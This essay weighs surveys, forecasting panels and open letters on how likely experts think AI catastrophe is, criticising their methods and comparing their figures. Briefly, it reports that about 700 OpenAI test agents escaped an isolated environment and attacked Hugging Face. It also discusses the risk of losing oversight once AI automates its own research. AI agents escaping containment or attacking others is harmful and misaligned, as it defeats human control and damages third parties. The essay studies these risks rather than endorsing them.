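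Van Erven's complaint is also less damaging than it sounds. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was twice as high when AI Impacts named a cause, which was people's inability to control advanced AI. More detail about how extinction might happen would therefore probably have raised the answers, though it might not have made them more accurate.

AI Impacts has not answered a harder form of the objection. Every version of the newer question mentions extinction or disempowerment, and respondents answer with a number. A researcher who had never considered the possibility might take the question as a hint that serious people do. Similar answers across the versions can't rule this out, because every version could give the same hint.

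Dietterich's refusal also matters for the response rate, since every skeptic who declines for his reasons makes the remaining sample look more worried. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace thinks people with such motives could at the very most be something like 10% of non-respondents, and that they would have only a small effect on the results. The effect would be small if the other non-respondents resemble those who answered. Ten percent of non-respondents would be 9% of everyone invited in 2024. If all of them would have given less than 10%, the share at or above 10% would fall from 51% to 46%. But twelve replies out of so many thousands are almost no evidence about how common such refusals are.

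### Do people mean 5% when they say 5%?

Most AI researchers rarely have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write "5%" because it feels like a small number. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

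AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if 5% meant "almost zero" while 10% meant 10%. As far as Grace knows, the experiment has been done only once. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. If thinking harder about rare events lowered people's estimates, theirs would more likely be lower.

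These are good arguments against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and write down a larger one. But many may not have any number in mind until they are asked, in which case the form of the question partly determines their answer. The inconsistent medians for losing control and for all causes together suggest this, and they mean that the probabilities are too rough to distinguish 5% from 10%. Answers of 25% or more are still informative, because it is hard to see how so many researchers could have written them and meant "practically impossible".

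### Guesses without a model

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer. AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify their numbers, and there is no tested model they could use to calculate them. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk in detail.

Grace largely accepts the description. She writes that researchers' answers vary so widely that individual answers must, on average, be fairly inaccurate, and that nobody should act on the exact numbers. But she thinks the answers are useful for two reasons. First, the survey disproves the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide how strictly to regulate a technology. If no good model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's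 unstated guesses.

The first of these reasons is convincing. The second depends on how well informed the respondents are. AI Impacts' best evidence against bias is that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. This makes the survey more likely to represent the field, but it also means that many of the answers come from people with no special knowledge of whether humans could keep control of systems far more capable than today's.

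The surveys are decent evidence of what AI researchers believe but weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. A policymaker can rely on them to learn whether the worry is confined to a fringe, but not for a probability to put into a cost-benefit calculation.

### What happens when nobody mentions extinction?

The survey that Portfolio set against these results comes from University College London (UCL) and took a very different approach. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) started from 43,325 papers posted to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, in four categories related to AI. They found 165,226 authors, picked 99,516 at random and invited them in June 2024. The survey was unpaid and only in English. Over about a month, 7,595 people started it and 5,318 finished. After removing people who had not given consent, the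 team analysed 4,260 responses.

The central question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents answered it. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows the four most common worries and the three closest to the outcomes in AI Impacts' survey.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, for example by criminals | 10.6% |
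| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk, which they round to 3%, as a "corrective" to the attention that long-term dangers receive. They think researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Other answers are consistent with this view, since 87% of respondents said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% said the risks are greater. But 51% agreed that AGI, which the survey didn't define, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

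The 3% figure understates how common the concern is, partly because the team used many categories, none of which reached 11%. AI Impacts' question covers both extinction and disempowerment, and many people who worry about alignment and control presumably mean one of these. The three categories total 8.4%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one. That is about the same as misinformation, though far from a majority.

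O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' survey because it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks in other terms. The last point is fair, at least for the extinction questions. But the wide spread of answers clearly shows disagreement, and we know about it only because AI Impacts asked for probabilities. A researcher who answers "misinformation" hasn't told us how likely they think extinction is, or how sure they are.

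AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey in turn. It puts the response rate at 4%, says the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and complains that the choice of people to invite wasn't transparent. The 4% counts only the 4,260 responses analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey and is closer to how AI Impacts counts its own responses. They also explain clearly how they chose which authors to invite. The criticism about non-response bias is fair, since the team acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer but doesn't estimate the effect.

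If a low response rate is a reason to dismiss AI Impacts' results, it is a reason to dismiss these too. Of those invited, 3.7% answered the open question, so by the earlier calculation, the share of all invited authors who would name existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

### Why both surveys can be right

Naming a top worry means ranking risks, and that ranking depends on more than probability. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that AI will one day cause extinction or disempowerment, and is nearly certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year. She may name fraud as her greatest worry because it is sooner and more likely. Every AI researcher could likewise give extinction a 10% chance and name something else as their main worry. They could also all name extinction while giving it a 0.1% chance, because the loss would be so large.

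If both surveys describe roughly the same population, more than 40% of AI researchers would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or higher but name a different worry first. The surveys were about half a year apart, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

A person who really expected a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies would probably find it hard to worry more about misinformation. Some respondents may think the danger is centuries away, or have a milder kind of disempowerment in mind. Others may have written down a number without quite believing it. The UCL result is a reason to doubt that the probabilities strongly influence how researchers think about AI from day to day, though it can't show that they consider extinction very unlikely.

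### The people and events the surveys miss

The AI Impacts survey probably had too few respondents from frontier developers, and the UCL sample has a similar gap, since more than three quarters of its respondents worked at universities. Frontier staff are too few to move a median much even if all of them answered, but their absence matters because they see new systems first.

It isn't obvious which way their answers would differ. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more skeptical than the frontier staff that it would lead to explosive growth. But in the UCL survey, people who work in firms were more likely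 than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Both findings could be right, because most firms are not frontier developers. In the interviews, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research to themselves. If that happens, the academics who dominate the large surveys will know less over time about the systems they are asked to judge.

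Mitchell points out that AI Impacts also doesn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, many of whom would probably put more weight on present harms.

The surveys are also old for this field, since both teams collected their newest answers in 2024. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Two months later, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He is one person at one company, and nobody has yet put AI Impacts' questions to a large sample of researchers since these events.

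The newest poll, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, covered only 103 researchers who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In it, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random, a sample this small would give the 30% a margin of error of about nine points. A "major risk" could also mean much less than extinction, so the poll doesn't show whether the probabilities from 2024 have gone up.

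## Do forecasters and other expert panels give similar answers?

If many conference authors are guessing, it may help to ask practised forecasters instead, or to give specialists more time and ask for their reasons. Several organisations have tried these approaches, and their estimates of the chance of an AI disaster range from well under 1% to 70%. Most of these estimates are for different disasters, but when AI experts and superforecasters answered an identical question in 2022, the experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters'.

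### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. The Institute surveys the same panel about once a month, asks for written reasons, and can score many of the forecasts later.

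In the survey's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years (more than 800 million people today). The table gives the median expert's estimate, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
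|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are *conditional* forecasts. The experts assumed that a scenario had come true and then estimated the chance of a catastrophe, so the 10% doesn't depend on whether they expect rapid progress. The scenarios cover AI progress only until 2030. AI could develop slowly until then and still become superhuman in 2045, and an expert who thinks this is likely should include that danger in her estimate for the slow scenario.

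The Institute describes the difference between the two worlds as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but the speed of AI progress may not account for all of it. Rapid progress is more likely when governments are racing each other, for example, and such a race could be dangerous for other reasons too. Still, both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

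To get a single probability from these figures, we need to know how likely each scenario is. LEAP has also used a moderate scenario, so the calculation would be:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe, if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe, if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe, if rapid)

The Institute asked experts on its LEAP panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In November 2025, the Institute reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario. Critics in an online forum noticed that the panel had answered a different question, so the report did not supply the missing numbers.

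The answers to the two questions can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so her best forecast of the share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability. The Institute corrected its report but defended the question because it can score the answers in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI progressed. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which left no scenario for people who expect less.

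If 23% and 28% are nonetheless about right, and the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 comes to between 4% and 8%. This is only a rough estimate because it treats medians and averages from many people as one person's beliefs.

The same panel thinks a smaller disaster is much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, while the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A headline that experts expect a "major AI-driven harm event" is correct but easy to misread, because an event can qualify with 50 deaths, fewer than in many plane crashes.

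### The tournament of 2022

The Institute had used the same definition of a global catastrophe in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology estimated dozens of risks, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The table gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

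| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the Institute used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-run questions. Participants scored better the more closely they predicted other skilled forecasters' answers. This encourages careful thought as long as everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, but it can also reward correctly guessing the conventional answer. The background material on AI included a list of earlier forecasts and surveys, which may also have pulled people towards conventional answers.

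The AI experts' 12% is higher than the 10% from LEAP's median expert in 2026, even though the 10% assumes rapid progress. The gap more likely reflects who was surveyed than a drop in concern, which would be surprising given how much AI advanced between the two surveys. The tournament's AI specialists had volunteered for months of argument about threats to humanity's survival, whereas LEAP also recruits prominent economists and others who may have no special interest in the subject.

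### Three rounds with 272 specialists

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. A team led from MIT ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 272 experts in 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

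The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophic harm was over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows five of them.

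| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI has dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| People use AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrates power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI is misaligned | about 17% | 9% |
| Developers or states race each other | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are far higher than the 0.35% that the AI experts in the tournament gave for a global catastrophe by 2030, partly because the Delphi study defines a catastrophe much more broadly. Its definition covers anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to society on a similar scale. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example of such harm.

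The financial threshold may matter most, because the Delphi experts rated harm over five years and some may have counted the steady growth of AI-assisted cybercrime as a catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that level would total about $105 billion. AI doesn't cause all of these losses, but the FBI counts only what victims report to it, and LEAP's median expert expects the annual total to more than double by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly.

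Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. LEAP's smaller disaster has the same financial threshold and requires only 50 deaths. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, less than the Delphi experts gave for dangerous capabilities alone. LEAP's question is narrower in some ways, since it requires a single event and leaves out harms such as the collapse of democracy. But the choice of experts may also matter. Saeri's team recruited some of its experts through a public form that let people nominate themselves, and the experts rated only the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both choices may have favoured people with heightened concerns.

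The form of the question may also have raised the figures, since people who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. Even with precautions, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. One of these is that AI systems work less accurately for some groups than for others, which is a real problem, but it is hard to see how it would kill a million people by 2030.

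Many of the 18 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, the harm could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri's team did not ask for a combined probability and warns readers not to infer a high one.

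The experts also remained divided on the worst outcomes after three rounds of feedback. Their estimates of the typical harm were fairly similar, but they differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe is. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the risks they disagreed about more, and neither has yet caused a catastrophe to learn from.

### Safety leaders, security experts and a small poll

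The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees that February. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. None of them answered less than 5%, and nine answered 70% or more.

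The question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not only AI. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not apply the term to a future in which people deliberately hand control to a successor species that keeps many of their values. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely, and said the future might not be bad even then.

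The organisers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve full-time work. A reader of the results argued that the guest list also favoured one school of thought within the field. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence of what other experts would conclude from the same arguments.

When asked to name up to three fields that most need significantly more resources, only 15% of the leaders chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. On average, the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. So even the most worried experts don't always call for more technical research.

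The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, partnered with the Future of Life Institute to survey 111 national security experts for its report *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to the think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. This question avoids the problem of what people mean by "5%", because each respondent compares the risk with their own limit. But two people who give the same probability can still answer differently if one is willing to accept more risk.

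Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 38% chose misuse by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years, 28% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20% chose misaligned AI. In addition, 39% wanted frontier AI development to slow down and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. These groups total 55%, but the poll is too small to establish that most researchers want a slowdown or a halt. Cybernews is a commercial publisher with an interest in striking results, and Playtech's article doesn't explain how Cybernews recruited the researchers or how many declined.

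### Comparing the panels

The table sets the main results beside those from AI Impacts' survey.

| Panel and date | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | The same panel | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | Median 62% |
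| Tournament, 2022 | About 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Delphi study, September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | Mean about 17% |
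| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Self-improving AI poses a "major risk" to humanity | Five years | 30% find it very plausible |

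Most pairs of rows differ in several columns, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the question. The tournament is the exception, since both groups answered both questions at the same time. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was about a sixth of the AI experts', and their median for extinction was about an eighth. Within each group, the median for extinction was between a quarter and a sixth of the median for a catastrophe, so the choice of people mattered slightly more here than the choice of outcome. The AI experts' median for a catastrophe was 12%, more than 30 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction.

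The estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. The AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100. The Delphi figures are especially striking because they are among the highest in the table despite having the earliest deadline.

Experts' professions seem to affect their answers less than one might expect. In the first three waves of LEAP, the Institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts to questions about AI progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. In the University College London survey, 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was consistent between academia and industry.

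How worried people already are predicts their answers much better than whether they are forecasters or other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* because they disagreed. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%. An organiser could get almost any figure between these two by changing the mix of people invited, while asking the same question.

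### What can a forecasting record tell us?

Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events a short time away, and that record may not help much with a technology that doesn't exist yet. They have also become less cautious about AI since 2022, at least on questions about how fast it will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The Institute's summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster figure for a global catastrophe, so it isn't clear whether the gap between the two groups has closed on that question too.

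Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI will progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel forecast in late 2025 how AI systems would score on a hard programming test. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026. The Institute found that AI models had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Since the panel thinks faster progress is more dangerous, a panellist who has underestimated progress should probably move her risk estimate some way from the figure for slow progress towards the one for rapid progress.

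If there is no AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, that might do little to show which group was right. The tournament's AI experts gave that outcome an 88% chance and the superforecasters gave it 97.87%, so it is only 1.11 times as likely on the superforecasters' view (0.9787 / 0.88). Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by about 53% to 47%. The same calculation for extinction, if it hasn't happened by then, gives 51% to 49%.

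We can learn more from forecasts for the next few years, although who turns out to be right can depend on their exact wording. The median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

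The question about an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage may be the most useful one to watch. If such an event happens before 2031, anyone who thought it very unlikely will have reason to rethink their estimates of larger risks. But nobody knows how well accuracy in forecasting an event with 50 deaths predicts accuracy in forecasting one with 800 million.

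## What have researchers said and signed in public?

Between March 2023 and September 2026, many researchers signed five prominent statements warning about AI, and some employees of frontier developers went further on their own. The statements show that some of the most senior scientists in the field are worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Researchers could sign any of the five without believing that catastrophe is more likely than not.

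### From a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. No such pause followed, and developers have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4.

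Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this concern and see how many others shared it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff verified signatures by email or personal contact, and no leaders of Meta had signed. The signatures can show only what the signers believe, so the Center went too far in claiming that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems.

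The sentence contains no probability, so a scientist who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 90% could both sign it.

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more on 22 October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence here means AI that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task. One scientist who signed stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

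When The Decoder published *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed the warning. The Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. The signatories include researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, but also non-experts such as Prince Harry, so the total doesn't show how many experts signed.

The signatories of this statement put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence, who would first have to convince most of the field. The signatories don't claim that researchers agree about the danger. Researchers' estimates of the risk are so far apart that convincing most of them could take decades, even if the optimists are right.

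### The letter from inside the companies

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several frontier developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They see a "real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them once AI automates AI research. They add that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

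In an open letter, employees of leading AI companies call for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

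None of Meta's leaders signed in 2023, but the company is represented among the July letter's signatories. The change is partly due to hiring. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley and the July letter as a vice president at Meta.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

The latest of the five papers is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, dated 28 September 2026. In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI systems could soon take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. Only a few thousand people do frontier AI research today. Developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build even better systems.

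The researchers fear that new dangers, such as AI-enabled pandemics, would arrive faster than society could adapt. People might also lose oversight of the research and then of the systems it produces, and a company or state could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive one. In the most extreme case, they warn that humanity could die out, as the Korean reporter 정 (2026) relates in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

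Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion far from certain, according to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Shortages of computing power, long training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could all prevent it. But they cite preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome some of these obstacles. They therefore argue that governments should prepare for an explosion whether or not one is likely.

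They want auditors inside frontier developers, mandatory reports on how much AI research is done by AI systems, and emergency plans. They also want governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as a limit on how fast capabilities advance or the option to shut down dangerous experiments.

The paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the company employees signed in a personal capacity. Yann LeCun, whom the press often groups with Hinton and Bengio as the "godfathers" of AI, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

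Some of the paper's most striking evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Clark's position may help him judge that figure, but outsiders can't check it. We also can't tell from the paper how common its view is. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, more respondents rejected the argument for an intelligence explosion than accepted it, and nobody has asked a large sample the same question since AI systems began to do research.

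### Which claims do the statements support?

The table compares the main demand of each statement with the five claims that "experts agree AGI is dangerous" can stand for.

| Statement | Signatories | Main demand | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 people | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | The risk is not negligible; development should slow down (temporarily) |
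| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | The risk is not negligible; reducing it should be a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 people | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | The risk is not negligible; development should slow down (for superintelligence) |
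| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,324 employees of AI companies | Build the tools for a later slowdown | The risk is not negligible |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | 22 authors | Monitor automated AI research and prepare to constrain it | The risk is not negligible; reducing it should be a global priority |

None of the five has more safety research as its main demand, even though 72% of respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey wanted it. That may be because campaigners have little to gain from petitioning for something hardly anyone opposes.

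The two statements that call for an immediate stop to some kind of AI development both came from a campaign group. The two from 2026, which company scientists helped to write or signed in large numbers, are about being able to stop later, so the demands have not simply become bolder over time. People with influence over the technology may only be willing to sign something milder, or they may think an immediate halt would do more harm than good.

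### What signatures can and can't show

A petition provides even less evidence than a survey about the views of people who didn't take part, because it doesn't record disagreement. True support in a group can be anywhere from the share who signed to 100%.

Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" from each company with its number of employees on LinkedIn on the day the statement appeared. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three companies' combined staff. Employees who didn't sign may still have agreed with the statement, so support could have been anywhere from 4% to 100%. A count of people who read it and refused to sign would narrow the range, but none of the five statements comes with one.

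Another reason the 4% is a poor guide to what AI researchers think is that it covers all employees, including many who don't work on AI models. Not all 1,324 signatories are researchers, either. The list of names that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied for *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day includes a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic. On the other hand, Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies signed.

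The signatures aren't independent either. Of the 1,134 on that list, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. His support may have made it easier for them to sign, or people who were already worried may have chosen to work there. The statements also overlap, since at least seven of the September paper's 22 authors had already signed the extinction statement or the July letter. The five statements are therefore weaker evidence than five from separate groups would be.

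Vague wording makes it harder still to tell what the signatories agree on. The July letter mentions the need to "address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose critique Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the public will take this to mean models that hack other companies, and that many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz supports the letter, but he agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and thinks this was the right choice for attracting signatures. Miller's condition of social calibration is meant to rule out this kind of agreement, in which people accept the same words but mean different things by them.

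The signatories disagree with one another, as The Decoder noted and their own comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy does not favour stopping and looks forward to artificial superintelligences living alongside people. Still, they all signed a fairly specific request for tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, so the letter is good evidence that over a thousand people at these companies want such tools.

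### Individual warnings

Two signers of the July letter disagreed in public six weeks later. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He accused them of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware). *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thinks Anthropic is racing because it believes it is the only responsible developer. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but said the company was trying its best.

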